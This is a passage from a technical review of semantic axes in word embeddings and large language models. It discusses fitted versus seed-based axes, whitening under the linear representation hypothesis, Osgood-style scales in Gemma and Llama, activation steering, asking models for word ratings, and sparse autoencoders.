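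The measure probably contributed too. A GloVe axis has 300 numbers, too few to fit more than 900 training words exactly, so the bonus for training words shrinks. The versions of BERT and RoBERTa used here have 1,024 numbers per word and can still fit nearly all the training words. All the gains in the table are with those two models, and GloVe's scores fell on both features.

### Ratings without seeds

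It would be natural to conclude from the scrambled ratings that ratings can never replace seeds. Neu and colleagues show otherwise. They kept the ratings and changed the loss. For each pair of training words with clearly different ratings, the program pays a penalty unless the higher-rated word is ahead on the axis by at least a margin *m*. If the higher-rated word is at position *p* and the other at *q*, the penalty is

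max(0, *m* − *p* + *q*).

This loss uses only the order of the ratings, and a pair that is already far enough apart adds nothing to it. With ratings alone, it did as well on new objects as the old loss did with both ratings and seed words.

They also tested it on ratings of 1,200 nouns for six qualities related to animacy, such as being alive, thinking and pursuing goals. The ranking method put 78 per cent of pairs of test words in the right order, with an average correlation of 0.79. The older loss without seeds managed 52 per cent and a correlation of 0.05. (The paper's detailed tables appear to have swapped the two methods' results for thinking, since the averages come out right only if one swaps them back.)

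The explanation for 50 objects doesn't apply to that failure, because each test left 960 nouns for training, far too many for an axis with 300 numbers to fit perfectly by accident. The older loss may be the cause. It is zero when *f*, *c* and *b* are all zero, whatever the ratings are, so fitting can reduce the error just by shrinking all three. Converting a position back into a rating requires dividing by *c*, so a tiny *c* also magnifies every mistake, which would explain FIT's enormous errors. Shrinking everything to zero doesn't eliminate the ranking loss, because words that all sit at zero incur the full penalty.

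Neu and colleagues wanted to use the axes to study why English speakers accept "the frozen lake" but not "the played child". Linguists have suggested that verbs for deliberate actions tend not to work in this construction. Verbs are hard to rate for animacy, so the researchers fitted the axes to nouns and then projected 138 verbs onto those axes. Of the six axes, the one for movement best predicted which verbs people accept, and the one for pursuing goals was the worst predictor.

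The goal axis's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with people's goal ratings for new nouns, but only 0.29 with their ratings of how intentional the action described by each verb is. The two questions are not quite the same, but a drop this large suggests that a fitted axis may not be accurate much beyond the kind of word it was fitted to.

### From one feature to thousands

A fitted axis covers one feature. Psychologists have also asked volunteers to list whatever properties come to mind for a concept, such as "has a beak" or "is found in kitchens". One such collection has 541 concepts and 2,526 properties, and another has 638 concepts and 2,725 properties. Asking people about every English noun would take too long, so Derby and colleagues trained a program, Feature2Vec, to predict the lists from GloVe vectors.

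One method adapts word2vec's training to learn a vector for each property, as word2vec does for each neighbouring word. The concepts' vectors come from GloVe and stay fixed. Properties end up in the same space as words, and the ones nearest to "kingfisher" are its predicted properties. Unlike an axis, which has seed words at both ends, the vector for "has a beak" needs no opposite.

If people listed 12 properties for a concept, Derby and colleagues took the program's first 12 and counted how many matched.

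| Share of properties recovered | First collection, training | First collection, new | Second collection, training | Second collection, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier regression method | 68.7% | 33.0% | 65.4% | 40.7% |
| Feature2Vec | 90.7% | 35.3% | 90.3% | 44.3% |

Feature2Vec improved on the earlier method by 22 to 25 points on concepts in its training set, but by only 2 to 4 points on new ones. As with the scrambled ratings, nearly all of the better fit came from memorizing the training data. The scores for new concepts are somewhat too low, because volunteers do not list everything they know and a true property missing from their list counts as a mistake. For "dragon", which was in neither the training nor the test set, the program's top ten properties included having claws and a tail, flying, being dangerous and, less obviously, being grey.

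### More accuracy, less assurance

For "kingfisher", a new concept, the first ten predicted properties included wings, feathers, a beak and laying eggs. These properties came from volunteers' descriptions of other birds. The prediction can therefore succeed even if GloVe contains none of these facts, as long as the vector for "kingfisher" is similar to those of other birds.

A fitted axis can also score a new word correctly just because the word is similar to ones people have rated. Of all the axes that match a set of ratings exactly, the shortest is a weighted sum of the rated words' vectors, so a new word's score on it is a weighted sum of its dot products with those vectors. If people have rated a hurricane as dangerous, a typhoon will come out as dangerous because the two words are similar, even if no direction in the embedding represents danger. An axis built from the seed words "safe"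 and "dangerous" rules this explanation out because it uses no ratings of hurricanes.

Supervision, the use of people's answers in building the axis, improves accuracy but makes it harder to tell where the knowledge came from. That hardly matters to someone who needs danger ratings for 10,000 more nouns and can check a few hundred of them, but it matters a great deal for the question Grand and colleagues asked, which was what reading alone could teach.

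Fitting a danger axis to animals only and testing it on weather and sports could restore some confidence in the fitted axes. Tornadoes and tigers have little in common besides danger, so similarity would be a less likely explanation if the axis succeeded. Fitting an axis to scrambled ratings and then scoring new words would also give a baseline for the extended measure. Erk and Apidianaki scrambled the ratings, but only to check whether the axis could fit them.

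Erk and Apidianaki point out that the trade-off in using human ratings is different in social science. A psychologist studying how people think about animals can treat the average rating as the right answer. But if a sociologist studying prejudice in newspapers fits an axis to human ratings, the axis may partly measure the raters' own prejudices. A seed-based axis is safer for that purpose, provided the seeds don't introduce the same prejudices.

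Plisiecki, Leniarska and colleagues (2026) use a different kind of supervision in a method called the Supervised Semantic Differential. They start with texts labelled with a psychological measurement of their writers, and look for how the meaning of a concept shifts with that measurement. Nobody has to rate the words or choose the two ends of a scale beforehand, so researchers can discover from the texts what the shift consists of.

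## Semantic axes in large language models

A large language model offers several sets of vectors from which one could build a semantic axis. The first is an input table, the embedding matrix, with one fixed vector per token. As in BERT, these vectors then pass through layers that mix in information from other tokens, though here only from earlier ones. Researchers call the vectors inside the layers activations. To predict the next token, the model compares the last token's final activation with every row of an output table, the unembedding matrix. If *h* is this activation and *u* is a token's output vector, the token's probability is proportional to

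e^(*h* · *u*).

The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and represents each one as a vector of 4,096 numbers. Google's Gemma uses the same embedding table for input and output.

The tables are awkward to use because many words have no row, and others share a token with unrelated words. Llama 2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so neither table contains a vector for the whole word. The French word "bas" has a row, but the same token also begins "basalt" and "basil". Activations can represent words that have no row, since one can average them over all of a word's tokens.

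### The linear representation hypothesis

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept, such as whether a text is in French or English, as a direction in its vector space. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguished three claims that researchers make under this name:

- The differences between paired words such as "king" and "queen", or "man" and "woman", are parallel.
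- A dot product with a fixed direction shows which value of the concept an activation favours.
- Adding a fixed vector to an activation changes the concept in the model's output without changing other concepts.

In the output table, the second claim follows from the first with very little work. Dividing one token's probability by another's and taking the logarithm gives

log [ *P*(queen) / *P*(king) ] = *h* · (*u*(queen) − *u*(king)).

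An axis built from output vectors therefore has an exact meaning. If an activation's dot product with "big" minus "small" is 2, the model gives "big" e² (about 7.4) times the probability of "small" as the next token. The equation does not apply to scoring a token's vector on an axis built from the same table of vectors, so that case has the same theoretical gap as word2vec.

The third claim needs a different vector from the second. Suppose the output axis from English to French is (1, 0) and the one from male to female is (1, 1). Adding (1, 1) to an activation raises the log odds of female words by 2 but also those of French words by 1. Adding (0, 1) raises the log odds of female words by 1 and leaves those of French words unchanged. The best direction for changing a concept is therefore generally not that concept's axis, unless the axes are at right angles.

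### Whitening

Whether two axes are at right angles is partly arbitrary. In the example, the axes have a cosine of 0.71. If we replace every output vector (*a*, *b*) with (*a* − *b*, *b*) and every final activation (*p*, *q*) with (*p*, *p* + *q*), all the dot products between activations and output vectors stay the same, so the model makes exactly the same predictions. But the axes become (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine is 0. Training rewards correct predictions, so it does not directly favour either version. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is really a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same.

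Park and colleagues proposed a rule for choosing among the versions. Concepts that can vary freely should be at right angles. Language and gender can vary freely, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination, whereas a word cannot change from English to French and from English to Russian at once. They also assumed that the language of a word drawn at random from the vocabulary says almost nothing about its gender, and likewise for other such pairs of concepts. Under these assumptions, a suitable transformation is

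*g* = *C*^(−1/2) (*u* − *m*),

where *m* is the average output vector and *C* is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the output vectors vary together. This is whitening. Afterwards the vectors vary equally in every direction.

If the vectors' first number has three times the standard deviation of their second, and the two are uncorrelated, whitening divides the first number by three, apart from an overall scale. This changes the axes (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8, to (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles.

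Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Llama 2. Most were grammatical, such as the step from "accept" to "accepted", but others included male–female, small–big and several pairs of languages. The researchers left out each word pair in turn and compared the difference between its two vectors with the average difference for the concept's other pairs. The left-out differences matched the average far better than differences between random words did, except for the step from a thing to its part, such as "bus" to "seats". The axis from common to rare words overlapped with many unrelated concepts until whitening removed most of the overlap.

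They also changed the model's predictions. In the context "Long live the", a small step in the male–female direction made "queen" the most likely next word. In "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", even the largest reported step made "woman" the most likely next word, ahead of "queen".

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that whitening makes almost everything perpendicular. After whitening, words for joy lay around zero on an axis for sadness, not at the negative end as one would expect. A made-up category containing "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus" behaved much like the real category of mammals. So did real categories when their output vectors were random and untrained.

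Concept directions have cosines near zero after whitening partly because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. In *d* dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√*d*, or 0.016 in Llama 2's 4,096 dimensions. A cosine near zero after whitening is therefore poor evidence that the model represents two concepts separately.

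The objection was aimed mainly at *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.), a follow-up study that extended the theory to concepts with no natural opposite, such as being an animal. The objection is weaker against the Llama 2 results that do not rely on right angles, because random vectors would not pass the test with held-out word pairs and would not explain why "queen" replaces "king".

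### The semantic differential in an embedding matrix

People's ratings on Osgood's scales are strongly correlated, so it would be odd to force the scales to be at right angles to each other. In 2025, Kozlowski and colleagues studied whether axes in large language models have the same correlations.

Kozlowski and colleagues used Boutyline and Johnston's survey of 1,750 people, who were roughly representative of the American population. The survey repeated a 1958 semantic differential with the same 360 words, and about 24 people rated each word on each scale. Kozlowski and colleagues dropped 59 words that were not single tokens, which left 301. They also dropped 12 of the 40 scales, each because it nearly duplicated another, its ratings varied too much, or it had too few usable antonyms.

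For each of the remaining 28 scales, the researchers took the vectors for ten pairs of antonyms from the input table, scaled the difference between each pair to length 1, and averaged the ten differences to get an axis. A word's score was its cosine with that axis. The main tests used Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The researchers repeated the tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters and found somewhat weaker relationships.

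The correlations between the scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. If the values are roughly normally distributed, scores with these correlations would put 60 to 75 per cent of word pairs in the right order. The correlations are similar to the median of 0.47 that Grand and colleagues found with GloVe, but they compared objects only within a category, which is harder than ordering words as different as "fraud", "puppies" and "tornado".

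Whitening the vectors lowered the average correlation by about 20 per cent, so a correlation of 0.5 would typically become 0.4. Kozlowski and colleagues think this is because people's judgements draw on what the scales have in common. In the example with the axes (3, 1) and (3, −1), the first number might stand for Evaluation, which contributes to both soft–hard and kind–cruel. Whitening shrinks Evaluation to the same size as everything else, while human raters still give it more weight.

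Another explanation is that whitening also stretches directions in which the vectors hardly vary, and these may contain mostly noise. Shrinking only the few strongest directions could show which explanation is right. If the correlations with human ratings still fell by 20 per cent, noise would not be the cause.

Neither explanation means that Park and colleagues were wrong to use whitening. There is good reason to remove overlap between axes when turning "king" into "queen" without also changing its language, but not when predicting how people rate "king".

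### Do the scales go together as they do for people?

The 28 scales form 378 pairs. For each pair, Kozlowski and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two scales in the survey and between the words' scores on the two corresponding axes in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. Across all pairs, the survey correlations and the Gemma correlations had a correlation of 0.82. This fell to 0.73 when the Gemma correlations were calculated from every token in the vocabulary instead of the 301 survey words.

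Correlations between scores depend on which words are scored, so they also compared the axes directly. Many pairs of axes were nearly perpendicular, with cosines below 0.05, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.03. The cosines between axes correlated at 0.76 with the survey's correlations between scales.

A model has plenty of room for 28 separate axes, so lack of space does not explain the overlap. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) argues mathematically that the number of linear features a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons. The antonym lists might explain some of the overlap, since a pair such as "nice" and "nasty" would suit both good–bad and kind–cruel, but such shared pairs would themselves reflect how close the two scales are in meaning.

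Kozlowski and colleagues then used principal component analysis to look for the main directions of variation in the words' scores. Three components accounted for 40 to 55 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. If the 28 scales were unrelated, three would account for about 11 per cent. Three components accounted for a larger share in the survey than in the models.

| Component | Survey | Gemma 3 |
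|---|---|---|
| First | bad–good and sick–healthy; "fraud" and "thief" against "graceful" and "peace" | bad–good |
| Second | passive–active and slow–fast; "lazy" and "soft" against "sword" and "army" | blank–colorful and bland–savory; "plain" and "base" against "spicy" and "fiery" |
| Third | "plain", "chair" and "box" against "tornado", "child" and "puppies" | excited–calm and fast–slow; "calm" and "slow" against "rapid" and "danger" |

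The first component is clearly Osgood's Evaluation in both columns, and the third is close to Activity. The second matches Potency less well. Kozlowski and colleagues concede that in Gemma it is closer to "vibrancy" than to Potency, and spiciness has no obvious connection to strength.

The paper describes the survey as a clean reproduction of Osgood's three factors. This seems generous, because the scales that count most in the survey's second component, passive–active and slow–fast, belonged to Osgood's Activity factor in the 1950s. The paper calls the component Potency because of the words at its ends, such as "army". Some of the mismatch between Gemma and Osgood may therefore come from how principal component analysis divides up the variation, and not from Gemma.

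### Moving a word along an axis

High correlations with human ratings show that the input table contains the associations, but not that the model uses them. To test whether it does, Kozlowski and colleagues changed the table and checked how this affected the model's answers.

The researchers asked the model whether it associated a word such as "winter" more with "kind" or with "cruel", and recorded the probability of each answer. To reduce the influence of wording, they averaged over all ten antonym pairs and both orders. They then moved the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful" by 35 per cent of its length, scaled it back to its original length and asked again about "kind" and "cruel".

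Moving along one semantic axis changed the models' answers on other scales roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two axes. In the smallest Gemma model, the changes averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs of axes. The effect was weaker but still clear in the two larger models.

Part of this result is simple geometry. Suppose that "winter" starts at right angles to both axes, and that the cosine between the axes is 0.3. After the move, its cosine with the kind–cruel axis is

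0.35 × 0.3 / √(1 + 0.35²) ≈ 0.10.

Moving a word towards "beautiful" also moves it towards "kind", by an amount proportional to the cosine between the two axes. A cosine of 0.15 would produce half the shift that a cosine of 0.3 does. This would also be true of random vectors.

Geometry alone doesn't explain the change in the answers, because the word's position could have had no effect on the later layers. It might have affected them in two ways. The later layers may respond fairly directly to the input vector's position along the kind–cruel direction. Or they may represent "winter" as more beautiful, which then makes "kind" a more likely answer because beautiful things and kind things go together in the training text. Similarly, a person who has just heard that a stranger is beautiful might guess that she is also kind.

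Both explanations predict larger effects between axes with higher cosines, because the cosines follow people's associations so closely. One could distinguish the two by removing the part of the beautiful–ugly axis that lies along kind–cruel, then moving "winter" along what remains. This would hardly change its position on kind–cruel, so if the model's rating of winter still shifted toward kind, the connection would be arising in the later layers.

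The size of the move is another reason for caution. Moving a vector at right angles by 35 per cent of its length turns it by about 19 degrees, which is probably far more than most words differ from one another on a single axis. The experiment shows that the model responds to a large change along the axis, but not whether it relies on the axis when the vectors are unaltered. A better test of that would be to delete each word's component along the axis and check whether the model's answers become less accurate.

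### The same axes in deeper layers

In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline moved from the input table to activations. They kept all 360 words because they could average over tokens. They also averaged each word's activations over four prompts, using layer 8 of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and layer 40 of a 70-billion-parameter one.

The correlations with human ratings ranged from just over 0.3 to above 0.8, somewhat higher than in the input tables. Surprisingly, they were slightly higher in the smaller model. The first three components accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in the words' scores. They accounted for more than 45 per cent of the variation among the axes themselves in the small model and 33 per cent in the large one, compared with about 9 per cent for perpendicular axes.

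Principal component analysis divides up a space arbitrarily, so the researchers in this study also allowed the three directions from the model and the three from the survey to rotate. All three then matched well, so the model and the raters seem to share a three-dimensional space, although only Evaluation matched without rotation.

The researchers steered the models by adding an axis, scaled to 33 per cent of the activations' length, to the activations of the rated word in one layer. Effects on other scales again followed the cosines, but they were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model. Effects on the intended scale were also smaller in that model, by a factor of about ten.

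Kozlowski and Boutyline take this as a sign that the large model is hard to steer. The choice of layer could also matter. They intervened about 30 per cent of the way through the small model and 50 per cent of the way through the large one. By the middle of a model, the activations of other tokens may already contain information about the rated word, so changing that word's own activations would come too late. The axis matched people's ratings almost equally well in both models but had very different effects on their output, which suggests that a good match with ratings is a poor guide to an axis's influence.

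Other studies differ on which layers make such information easiest to find, perhaps because they looked for different things. In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (2025), classifiers predicted 20 common features, such as being edible, of 300 objects best from layers 2 to 7. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared maps of 17 emotions with people's ratings of how pleasant and exciting the words are. The maps matched the ratings better than chance in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma 2, but in only 17 of 32 layers of Mistral 7B, including all of the last 14.

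An axis from one layer may not work in another. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found a direction for pleasantness in Gemma 4 and in Apertus, an open model with 8 billion parameters, but it changed with layer depth. The direction was also cleaner when the researchers derived it from stories written by Gemma than from stories written by Apertus. For comparison, they cite a study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the two main directions of the emotion vectors correlated with pleasantness (0.81) and excitement (0.66).

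### Asking the model for a rating

Projection was the obvious way to get word ratings from GloVe, which only provides vectors, but researchers can ask a large language model for a rating directly. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) describes giving a model the same instructions as human raters, such as to rate how exciting a word is from 1 to 9, and asking it to reply with only the number.

*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared how 20 people and five models rated 766 words on ten dimensions. Each model's ratings correlated significantly with people's on every dimension, except GPT-3.5's on causality. Larger models' ratings matched people's more closely, but size explained only about 16 per cent of the variation in agreement.

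LLMs' answers depend on the wording of the question. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) warns that a model may interpret "familiarity" differently from the researcher, and suggests spelling out assumptions such as whether the imagined rater is an adult or a child.

Researchers can also use the probabilities a model assigns to words instead of its numerical answers, but the results still depend on wording. *RPAM* (2026) used models' output probabilities to measure how pleasant words are and compared the results with human ratings. With one set of five terms, switching templates raised the correlation from 0.44 to 0.77 for an instruction-trained Mistral model and from 0.71 to 0.79 for the older GPT-2. In a separate check, leaving out the method's normalisation step reduced correlations of 0.79 and 0.85 to −0.37 and 0.02.

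The probabilities a language model assigns to sentences may distinguish opposites better than they rank things in between. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) compared the probabilities of sentences such as "The cucumber is cool" and "The cucumber is warm" with counts of how many of 30 people had listed each property. The human counts nearly always favoured one property overwhelmingly. The models' relative probabilities were more evenly spread, but they still predicted well which property people had listed. Such data cannot show whether a model orders cool things correctly, because even people would struggle to say whether a cucumber is cooler than a cellar.

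These figures come from different words and ratings, so they do not show whether asking is more accurate than projection. Kozlowski and colleagues collected both axis scores and the models' answers for the same words and scales, which would allow a direct comparison. However, they used the answers only as a baseline for moving words and did not report how well the answers matched the survey.

Asking a model to rate a word measures something different from scoring the word's vector in the input table, even if asking proves more accurate. Word ratings are widely available online, and a model trained on them could partly be repeating them. Its answer also depends on every layer and on any training in how to respond to users. A score from the input table shows what information is in a token's vector before the model processes any text.

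### Opposites and sparse autoencoders

Building a semantic axis requires choosing a contrast in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, without a preselected contrast. It then rewrites each activation as a sum of only a few features. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts in which it is active. Like POLAR's profile, the result describes a vector with a long list of amounts, but most of the amounts are zero and the features are not defined by antonyms.

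*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared such features with simpler methods in two sizes of Gemma 2. One of these methods, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation for texts without a concept from the average for texts with it. SemAxis builds an axis the same way, except that it uses the concept's opposite instead of its absence. Difference-in-means therefore also applies to concepts that have no opposite, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, one of the paper's examples.

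The simpler methods were trained on 144 short texts per concept, written by language models. Some test texts used a word related to the concept, but in a different sense. Difference-in-means was among the best methods at detecting concepts, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Plain prompting was the best method for making a model write about a concept, and sparse autoencoders again did worse than difference-in-means.

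The comparison is somewhat unequal, because difference-in-means had labelled examples of the exact concept being tested, while the autoencoder had to rely on a feature whose label might be wrong. But Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the autoencoders' own lists of labels, so each concept should have had a matching feature. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the conclusion and reports that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines on AxBench's ratings with one of the same Gemma models.

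Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, attribute part of the autoencoders' poor performance to how they handle opposites. In the usual designs, a feature's value can't be negative. A semantic axis from female to male represents both "woman" and "man" with one direction, but these autoencoders need two features pointing in opposite directions.

Their remedy is to keep the amounts furthest from zero, regardless of sign. If the amounts are 5, −6 and 1 and there is room for only one, the usual method keeps the 5 and theirs keeps the −6. In one of their examples, a single feature was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. Across four language models, they report that their method reconstructs activations more accurately than the usual designs, and that its results match or sometimes exceed those of difference-in-means.

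*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that allowing negative amounts reduced reconstruction error by around 30 to 40 per cent on artificial data but increased it on activations from a language model and a vision model. The paper suggests that differences in training may explain why its results conflict with those of Zhu and colleagues. Better reconstruction would not be conclusive anyway, because *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) found that designs with a better balance between accuracy and sparsity were not necessarily better at separating the senses of a word.

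It is also not obvious that opposites should share a feature. A farewell party can be both happy and sad, while a tax form is usually neither. On a single sad–happy axis, both may end up near the middle, just as an Osgood questionnaire used the same middle mark for "both equally" and "irrelevant". With separate features for happiness and sadness, the party could score high on both and the tax form zero on both.
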